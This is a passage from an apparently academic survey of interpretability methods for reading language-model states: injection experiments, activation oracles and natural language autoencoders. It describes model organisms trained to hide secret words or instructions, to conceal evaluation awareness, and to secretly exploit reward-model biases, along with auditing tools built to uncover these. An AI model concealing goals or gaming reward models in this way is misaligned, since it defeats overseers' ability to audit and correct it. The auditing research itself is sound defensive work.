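Lindsey's measure of success combines detecting an injection with naming its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and counted only coherent answers. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for claiming an injection and 12.9% for naming the concept. In a few dozen trials without an injection, neither model claimed one.

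When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual and then guessed a common, concrete word. If they had partial access to the content, we would expect their errors to be related to the injected concept.

Lederman and Mahowald think the correct names come from steering, the tendency of a model to talk about a concept whose vector has been added to its activations. To test this, they stopped adding the vector once the question ended. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply and correct names after about 15 to 43 words, which is also consistent with steering taking time to overcome the guess "apple".

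If this account is right, naming the concept in Lindsey's experiment works much like self-patching. The later layers turn a vector into text, which requires no knowledge that the vector is present. Only detecting the injection requires more than this.

Even the detection rates are somewhat inflated, because part of the effect comes from a general readiness to say "yes" to odd questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. With a strong injection at one of the layers where it did distinguish the two cases, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and 16.3% of coherent answers agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have received an injection more often than it made these other claims, so some specific signal remains.

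In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave the model less help. They added the vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a conversation's first exchange, whose wording was fixed, and removed it before asking the question. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through the stored activations of the earlier text. Without further explanation, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the model had read a short document on how transformers could access their earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

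They also asked the model which of nine concepts had been injected, and it answered with a number from a shuffled list. They scored the answers by mutual information, which is how many bits of information the answer gives about the true concept. Perfect identification would give $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. The same document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best combination of prompts reached 1.66. With that combination, the model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". They took these readings from a layer near the top of the network because the signal fades in the last few layers.

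This result is compatible with content-agnostic detection, although it looks like evidence against it. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a model can retain information about a concept without identifying it as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their test cannot rule this out. A leftover trace of "programming" might just make that item on the list more prominent. The same model did about equally well when the prompt wrongly said that its weights had been changed, which suggests that it can't identify what was done to it. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when it was given the document that helped Qwen.

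### Gate heads and router heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of the network that produce such reports. Their prompt contained ten labelled tokens. They added a concept vector at one of these or at none, and the model had to answer with the label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't infer anything from its own text and nobody had to interpret a long reply. For concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well, the three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

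An attention head is one of the parallel units that carry out a layer's attention step. Zou and colleagues ran each prompt with and without an injection and swapped the outputs of selected heads between the two runs. In the middle layers, they found a group of 32 heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, whose outputs affect whether the model reports any position at all. Replacing the outputs of these "gate" heads with those from the run without an injection made the model answer "none" more often, even though the injected vector was still present. The opposite swap made the model report injections that hadn't happened.

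In a later layer, one or two "router" heads help select which position the model reports. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to a different token, the model most often reported that token's label, though the effect was weaker in one of the three models. When they combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the router outputs' position. Restoring the gate heads to their normal values suppressed the report even when the router outputs still carried a location.

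A model can have information about where its activations changed and still report no change. This fits the fading signal in *Latent Introspection* and makes a denial poor evidence that nothing changed. The mechanism concerns whether and where a change occurred, and the task never requires the model to name the concept. But the gate doesn't respond to every disturbance. When Zou and colleagues added random vectors of the same length, the models located them less often than chance. Detection seems to depend on the vector having a meaning for the model, even if the model can't report that meaning.

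### Is a self-patched description a self-report?

Self-patching easily meets the causal half of Comșa and Shanahan's test, since only the vector passes from the source run to the copy. It is less certain to meet the accuracy half, because the copy's remaining layers can add facts such as Diana's dates. Self-patching does not give the model privileged access under Song and colleagues' definition, because a third party with the weights and the vector can carry out the whole procedure.

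Metacognitive representation is the only one of Lindsey's conditions that self-patching clearly fails. In his view, methods such as Patchscopes and SelfIE use a model's access to its internal states, but the model isn't aware that it is analysing them. The Diana prompt supports this, because Vicuna describes x exactly as it would describe any other name in the list. Self-patching also fails Geiping's requirement that the state be current, because the state comes from a run on a different text.

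Shared weights are therefore the main reason to call the description a self-report, but they don't make the description about the model. "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales" describes a title. The researcher makes the claim that layer 5 represented that title, as they would with a probe. The same holds if a copy that receives the Eiffel Tower vector writes "a country in Europe". A researcher could ask the copy what the model assumes about its user, and the answer would at least be about a model. But an unmodified copy has never learned to connect such a question with a vector someone has placed at x.

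## What fine-tuning changes in the decoder

Fine-tuning can teach a copy to connect a question about a model with a vector at a placeholder, a connection that self-patching lacks. The copy learns from examples that each contain an activation, a question and the right answer. Activations are easy to collect, but right answers are hard to get because nobody can look up what an activation means.

### Planting the answer in the text

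In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) chose in advance what the activations should contain. Their target model processes a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, sometimes followed by a user's message and a reply. The decoder, which starts as a copy of the target, receives activations from this run and answers a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Training teaches it to give the answer that fits the instruction. Some examples include only the activations at the text after the instruction, so the decoder has to use whatever information attention has carried forward from the instruction.

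A different language model, which Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) identify in *Building Better Activation Oracles* as OpenAI's o1, wrote the control prompts, questions and answers. The answers therefore record o1's predictions about a model with a given instruction, and the target's activations are assumed to represent the same thing. The *LatentQA* abstract calls the data "pseudo-labeled". Bauer and colleagues also think that many of the answers are hard to recover from the activations. If so, training rewards the decoder for guessing.

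The original decoder is now mainly of historical interest, but the activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025 reuse its training data and general design. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the original and gives no scores for it, because the decoder's released code and checkpoint didn't work as a baseline.

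### How an oracle receives a vector

An oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then one question mark for each activation, then a question in ordinary words. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the activation $h_i$ at each question mark to

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert},$$

where $v_i$ is the activation from the target and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the length of a vector. The fraction keeps the direction of $v_i$ and sets its length to one. Multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ then makes the added vector exactly as long as the activation already at the question mark.

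This rule, called norm matching, puts vectors from any layer on the same scale. It also discards any information in the length of $v_i$. In self-patching, the researcher could get a different reading by choosing a different scale, whereas the oracle is trained with the scale this rule sets. The rule still involves a choice of injection strength. Bauer and colleagues found that a stronger injection slightly improved their overall results and raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%.

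Pan and colleagues replaced the activation at the placeholder instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing it after the second layer, training made the placeholder's own activations grow about 100,000-fold before the point of injection. Adding the vector avoided the problem.

For the three open models in the study, the oracle is a LoRA adapter of rank 64 on top of the target's weights. Each training example uses those weights twice, first with the adapter off to process a text and produce activations, then with the adapter on to answer a question about them. The target therefore stays the same throughout training, which avoids the stale labels that worried Geiping. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took about ten hours on a single graphics processor. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers retrained all the weights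 instead of adding a removable adapter.

### Who supplies the right answers

The training set contains about one million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The *LatentQA* data, written by o1 |
| Classifying a text | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing collections |
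| Predicting neighbouring text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before this? | The rest of the web page or conversation |

Karvonen and colleagues' labels describe the text that the target processed. They don't come from asking the target about itself or from measuring its states. By contrast, Choi and colleagues trained their decoder towards the target's revealed belief, and Geiping's labels were the expert numbers that the router had chosen.

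One example is the sentence "The city of Paris is in Italy." The right answer to "Is this statement true?" is "No", and training would reward the oracle for that answer even if the target represented the sentence as true. That would be a defect in a tool for finding out what the target believes, because belief and truth can differ, as they do when the target takes the tourist from Ohio to be French. The target probably agrees with the label nearly always on sentences this easy, so the defect may seldom matter during training. But the training doesn't reward the oracle for reporting the target's mistakes instead of the truth.

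Fine-tuning weakens the claim that the model is reporting on itself through the oracle, because researchers decide which answers count as correct. The procedure is like calibrating an instrument, where a technician measures samples of known composition and adjusts the instrument until its readings are right. The original weights still matter a great deal, because they supply the oracle's vocabulary, its general knowledge, and most of its ability to process the vector.

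The largest group of labels comes directly from the neighbouring text, so nobody has to judge what the right answer is. Training on these labels also seems to help. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each. The oracle with 60% text-prediction examples did better on most measures than the one trained only on the other two tasks. Bauer and colleagues are less satisfied with text prediction, because predicting how a web page continues mostly requires knowing what came before and depends little on the target's "thinking".

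Their replacement for the *LatentQA* data uses the target's output to make the labels. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits a chain of thought written by the target into two parts and writes a question about the second, which the oracle must answer from the activations of the first. This change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310 on a benchmark where zero means chance. The right answer now depends on what the target went on to write, which is closer to testimony than a label on a film review. Still, the target was working on a problem, not describing its own state, and Sonnet chose what to ask.

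### An oracle from before the split

When Karvonen and colleagues audit a secret-keeping model, the oracle and its target are separate offshoots of one ordinary chat model, and the oracle has trained only on that model's activations. If $W$ stands for the weights of the ordinary chat model, then

$$W_{\text{oracle}} = W + \Delta_{\text{oracle}}, \qquad W_{\text{target}} = W + \Delta_{\text{target}}.$$

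Fine-tuning teaches the oracle to answer questions about activations. The target's fine-tuning might teach it a secret word and train it not to reveal that word. The two models share only what they had before they were fine-tuned separately.

If the target learned its secret word after the split and the word appears nowhere in the conversation, nothing in the oracle's weights connects this target with that word. If the oracle then names the word more often than guessing would allow, the information must have come through the activations. A correct answer doesn't prove this for an association that both models learned before the split, such as the one between the Eiffel Tower and France, because the oracle could have drawn on its own weights.

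An oracle trained on the target's latest version can do worse than one trained on the ordinary model. In one set of word-guessing tests in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026), an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 35% for an oracle trained on a model that was hiding that same word.

### Secrets that the target learned to keep

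For their main tests, Karvonen and colleagues used models that Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues had built to keep secrets. In the first, called Taboo, twenty versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B had each learned to help a user guess a word, such as "moon" or "gold", without saying it. The word didn't appear in the training data. Karvonen's team told each model, "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", collected its activations and asked the oracle for the secret word.

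The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens, a technique that converts an activation directly into a list of likely next words. The oracle and its question were the same for all twenty targets, so an oracle that always guessed "moon" would be right about 5% of the time. The 21% score is therefore good evidence that the activations carried some of the answers.

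In the second test, Llama-3.3-70B had learned to follow hidden instructions without revealing them. The instructions were written in its prompt in base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters and digits. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best interpretability baseline. Anyone who decoded the prompt could read the instruction, so the result is weaker evidence that the oracle can recover information that exists only inside the model.

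The third test used the models that tailor their answers to a user of one gender and deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle named the gender correctly 97% of the time, and 99.5% when the researchers gave it only the last ten activations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the oracle had already practised telling whether a text was about a man on one of the seven labelled collections, so these figures are less impressive than they look.

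The oracle needed much less preparation than the earlier methods, some of which had up to four hand-tuned steps. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. They also had to choose which activations to supply. On Taboo, a single activation just before the reply worked better than the whole sequence, but more than one worked better on the other two tests. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't check which choice is best.

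In each of these tests, the oracle could state something that the target had been trained to withhold. The two models have separate weights, and that training changed only the target's. In this respect the oracle is like an outside instrument, such as a thermometer, whose reading doesn't depend on what the patient reports.

But revealing a secret isn't enough to make a method an external reading. The best method without access to activations had the target write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words such as "The secret is", and the target often revealed the secret. The oracle matched or beat this method on only two of the three tests. Nobody would call the target's own continuation an external reading, even though it too discloses what the target refuses to say when asked.

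The tests support the narrower conclusion that the oracle doesn't inherit reluctance the target acquired after the split. Any reluctance the ordinary chat model already had is also in the oracle's starting weights. Choi and colleagues' results on gender suggest that training can at least partly overcome it.

### Reading the difference between two models

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an oracle could help detect that a model's training had gone wrong. They made six models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Each fine-tuned model and its original processed the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The researchers subtracted one model's activations from the other's and gave the oracle the differences for the first ten tokens, with the question "Can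 you describe what is happening in this text?"

An auditing agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 received ten of the oracle's answers and could question both models before proposing what the training was about. Another model graded the proposal from 1 to 5. The average grade was 2, the same as an existing method that needed tuning for each case and slightly better than agents that could only talk to the models. A 2 means the agent identified roughly the right topic, such as finance, but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Higher scores may not have been possible, because only one of the six models gave noticeably misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

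The oracle had never received a difference between activations during training, so even a modest success suggests that it had learned something fairly general. A difference between two models' activations was never a state of either model, so a description of it can't be a model's report on its own state, even if it correctly describes what changed.

### How the builders of a test model affect the result

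All these targets are model organisms, models that researchers have deliberately given a known secret or fault to test detection methods. Training on a narrow topic can leave traces in the activations that are unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing in ordinary conversations, which made up 90% of the training data for the Taboo and gender models and half for the misaligned ones.

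In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the precaution of adding unrelated training data doesn't reliably make the test harder. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. For each quirk they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. They applied activation oracles to activations from unrelated prompts. Adding an equal amount of unrelated training data substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

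The training method mattered much more. Most model organisms get their quirk in an extra round of training at the end. Szablewski and colleagues also built versions in which the quirk was part of ordinary post-training, which is probably closer to how an unwanted trait would arise in practice. Oracles identified the quirk in these versions only 10.8% of the time. Another set of models learned a quirk by imitating the replies of a model that already had it. The oracles averaged 16.3% accuracy on these models, compared with 41.1% on the models that had learned the quirk directly.

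A score on one model organism therefore depends on both the oracle and the builder's training method. The experiments used models with only about one billion parameters, which may also be weak oracles, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. But the models showed their quirks about equally often, so differences in behaviour can't easily explain why some were much harder to read. The main comparisons also gave the oracle the differences between the model and an earlier version of it, which an auditor may not have.

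Secrets that change between conversations pose another difficulty. The Taboo models always hide the same word, but Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its reply when it recognised that it was being tested. They also trained it to avoid mentioning this in its reasoning. They then gave an oracle, built on the model from before this training, an activation from before the § appeared and asked it whether the trained model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment.

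Donnelly and colleagues scored the oracle by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the sign gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The oracle's best setting had a median AUC of 0.632 across four benchmarks, and on one of them it was indistinguishable from guessing. Since they chose that setting by its results on the same benchmarks, an auditor should probably expect a lower AUC. The linear probes they tried weren't reliable either.

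They also switched the adapter off and repeated the test, which shows what fine-tuning had contributed. At the same setting, the unmodified copy scored 0.362. A score that far below 0.5 means that the copy's answers tended to be the wrong way round, and reversing them would give about 0.64. In this case, the adapter may have taught the oracle which way to answer without giving it much more access to the information. (An auditor wouldn't know to reverse the answers, so this is still a useful thing to learn.)

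### Is the oracle's answer a self-report?

The oracle does well on the causal conditions. In the Taboo test, the same oracle answered the same question about twenty models, so its correct answers could vary only because the activations did. This meets the causal half of Comșa and Shanahan's definition, and the correct answers also meet Lindsey's grounding requirement. The test result is better evidence of a connection to the hidden state than the target's own statement, "I assumed you were French".

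Fine-tuning also teaches the oracle to answer questions about "the assistant" from a vector at a placeholder, so its sentences can be about a model, as Vicuna's description of Diana could not. Lindsey's remaining condition, metacognitive representation, requires the speaker to represent the state as its own. Nothing in the training encourages this. The questions refer to "the assistant" or "this text", and an oracle could answer all of them correctly while treating the vectors as coming from another model.

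The oracle fails on privileged access for the same reason as self-patching. In an audit, it also fails Geiping's first condition, that a model report on itself, under any sense of "same model". The oracle answers in a different run from the target, and its training has changed how it responds. Their weights also differ, because the oracle has an adapter and the target has been trained to hold a secret. Removing the adapter therefore restores the ordinary chat model they both started from, not the model with the secret. In these cases the oracle's answer is an external reading, even though the oracle and the target began as the same model.

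In the Eiffel Tower conversation, the target is the ordinary chat model, so removing the oracle's adapter would give back the target exactly. The oracle's answer still isn't a self-report, because it comes from a separate run and from a model with extra training.

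## Natural language autoencoders, where the check is also a copy

Training an activation oracle requires someone to supply the right answers. Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't, because each description is scored by how closely a second copy of the model can rebuild the activation from it. Researchers can measure this even when nobody knows what the activation means.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

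### The round trip

The method uses three copies of one model. The target stays frozen and supplies an activation $h$ from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer is a full copy that receives $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It processes $z$, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its last activation into an estimate of $h$.

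Writing $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the estimate and the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The researchers first scale every activation to length one, so the error concerns its direction. They report success as the fraction of variance explained,

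$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Training plain copies didn't work well because the verbalizer had never received a later-layer activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both copies a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text cut off at random points and summarized the features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce this summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

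Reinforcement learning then made the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors, while the reconstructor kept learning from the same descriptions. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to its earlier style. Leaving out a rescaling of the error, the verbalizer's training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(V(\cdot\mid h)\,\Vert\,V_0(\cdot\mid h)\big).$$

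Here $V_0$ is the verbalizer just after the warm start, the KL term measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved since then, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Reconstruction by itself doesn't require readable text. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while FVE increased.

### What the second copy can check

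The reconstructor has to match a real activation $h$, so the two copies can't score well just by agreeing with each other. The description has to carry information about $h$. But a wrong description can still score well if both copies use it consistently. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the user is Belgian" whenever the activation represents a French user. The reconstructor can learn to turn "Belgian" into the activation for a French user, and the error will be as small as if the word were right.

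The copies' shared weights also make a less contrived error possible. If an activation represents only the Eiffel Tower, the verbalizer may add "French" on its own, as an unmodified copy might. The reconstructor also associates the tower with France, so the addition may hardly change its estimate of the activation. The description would still score well even though it makes a false claim about what the activation represents.

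A third model, Opus 4.5, also shaped the verbalizer's wording. It wrote the summaries for the warm start from the text alone, without the activations, so the verbalizer learned to write what Claude would expect a language model to be thinking about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to Opus are leading and introduce unknown biases. The verbalizer kept the style of the summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, through the rest of training.

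The researchers did look for a private code between the two copies. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He had a model from outside the pair reword the descriptions. The median rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting the description of a different activation did, though 5% of rewordings moved it more than a quarter as far. (The outside model came from the same Qwen family, so the test could miss conventions that they all learned in pretraining.)

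These results make it unlikely that a private code explains most of the score. They don't resolve the French user example, because a good paraphrase would still include the claim that the user is French.

### What the Claude audits found

The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 included a case much like the Eiffel Tower conversation. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, it answered in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. These descriptions began before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each answered in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

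The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the study's best support for an NLA finding, because the search didn't depend on either copy. But it confirms the cause of the behaviour more directly than what any one activation represented.

Another test returned to the couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference, $\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)$, to steer the target:

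$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

Steering worked about half the time. When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The reconstructor made the vector, but the target wrote the new line, so the result is more than an agreement between copies. It is still possible that a vector made from text full of mice promotes the word "mouse" whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. Odd answers became more common than they did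 with a random vector, although neither word names a kind of number. (The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

The audit also looked for evaluation awareness, the model's suspicion that a conversation is a test. For each transcript, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random positions in the model's replies and counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any description indicated that suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary use. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards thinking about tests and fell when they steered it away. It stayed the same or fell when they made the prompts more realistic.

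Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, however, and every condition relied on the verbalizer to measure it. The verbalizer also misses cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, suspicion appeared in the model's own reasoning more often than the NLA detected it.

Finally, the researchers tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. It had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward model, which scores replies during training, and to hide this. An auditing agent with an NLA found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents with other interpretability tools found it less than 3% of the time.

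Unlike the oracle tests on secret words, these tests used an NLA made from the altered model itself, whose weights already held knowledge of the invented research paper behind the motive. The verbalizer could therefore have recalled the paper without finding it in an activation. However, an NLA trained at a later layer also started from the altered model and didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activations did matter. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It applied verbalizers made for ordinary models to versions that had since learned to hide a word, and the descriptions stated that word at 14% to 27% of positions.

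| Finding | Check beyond the description | Role of the two copies in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Language switching | Search of the training data | None |
| Planned rhyme | The target's next line after steering | The reconstructor made the steering vector |
| Evaluation awareness | Changes to the prompts and steering | The verbalizer supplied every measurement |
| Planted motive | Comparison with the motive the researchers had planted | None |

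### False details in fluent descriptions

The same descriptions contain many invented details. At the end of the couplet's first line, the verbalizer quoted "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that isn't in the passage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check such claims against the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at neighbouring positions was more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The share of false claims stayed about the same during training while reconstruction improved, so a rising FVE doesn't mean the description is becoming more accurate.

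They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true. Denamganaï made this test harder by changing a single claim and leaving nearly all the other words in place. In one description, he changed the user's interest in trademark compliance to copyright compliance. He then checked which version gave a reconstruction closer to the real activation.

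| Alternative to the original description | How often the original did better |
|---|---|
| Description of a different activation | 100% (320 comparisons) |
| Same description with one claim changed | 60.2% (35 conversations; 95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%) |

The reconstructor was more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim. Making one claim in the description false increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by about 0.06 degrees on average, while lightly rewording the description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees.

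Denamganaï assumes that the original description was true, which is doubtful because NLAs often invent details. If the verbalizer had made up the interest in trademarks, replacing it with copyright would swap one false claim for another, and neither should produce a better reconstruction. His 60.2% may therefore understate how well a reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones. It still means that a good reconstruction is weak evidence for any one detail.

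Bazzani and Mossing added a judge from outside the pair. For the last 50 steps of training, Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded claims that matched the text or its likely continuation and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially. When they used such a judge throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague instead. The judge also couldn't check claims about the model's inner state, for which an auditor most needs an NLA, so it neither rewarded nor penalised them.

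### How much depends on the first summaries

In 2026, researchers tested the influence of the warm start by changing the summaries Claude wrote for it. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, first with ordinary summaries and then with summaries Claude was told to make false.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
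| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction but left a large gap in plausibility. One likely reason is that Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last word still reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few correct words may account for most of the reconstruction.

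Training did remove some text. When Claude ended every summary by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. It took up space and was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help the reconstructor. False statements may have survived because those that vary with the activation can help with reconstruction.

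In this experiment, Opus 4.8 judged each claim's plausibility by whether it was true of the text, with partial credit. Nobody measured whether the claims were true of the target's computation, so a low score doesn't prove that a description misreports the model. But it gives an auditor little reason to trust the description on points that can't be checked against any text.

The model was small, and the NLAs trained on only 20,000 documents. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. About 64% of its thematic claims and 24% of its specific details were correct, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

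### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that a description explains anything. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part, which characterizes what the state does, wouldn't make the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would matter only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

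They interpret the deletion results in the same way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims, as we would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth. The deleted claims were all about the text, so the test didn't cover claims about what the model was doing.

In the steering experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" altered a claim about the model's situation, and the target's answers changed accordingly. This looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can change the reconstruction, but they point out that the score depends only on that change. The evidence that the state had an effect came from the target's behaviour.

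This seems right, and it suggests a practical use for the reconstructor. An auditor can edit a claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score was no evidence for the claim. If it does, the auditor can steer the target with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes in the way the claim implies. Šekrst and Geld propose this procedure themselves.

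Even successful steering may not show what the model believed before, because the added vector may work like a new sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers lose points. Here, a simpler check is to remove the formula from the system prompt. Opus 4.6 then always gave an odd number, so the formula must have influenced its choice. For evaluation awareness, the alternatives are harder to rule out, because a state that merely responds to artificial-looking prompts would also weaken when researchers make the prompts more realistic.

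*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NLA descriptions help predict what a model would do if its prompt were different. One example is a coding mistake by Gemma-3-27B, which misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A good explanation of the mistake should let someone predict this difference.

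Opus 4.8 tried to predict the effects of many such edits from the transcript, with and without an NLA's descriptions. The descriptions didn't improve its predictions for either target model. Activation oracles didn't help either. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but they explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. We would expect this from Šekrst and Geld's argument. Another possible explanation is that activations carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, as Bazzani and Mossing suggest.

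### An outside reading in the first person

In the blackmail test, one description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." It sounds like the target's own report. Šekrst and Geld call such output "a first-person presentation of a third-person interpretation", and compare the verbalizer with the faculty Carruthers thinks people use to interpret themselves. Unlike that faculty, the verbalizer interprets a stored vector from another run.

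The verbalizer's instructions support the paper's description. They tell the verbalizer that it is an AI researcher studying a vector from a language model, and nothing tells it that the vector came from a copy of itself. The sentence it writes isn't a self-report, even with the word "me" in it, because the verbalizer, like an activation oracle, runs separately and has had extra training.

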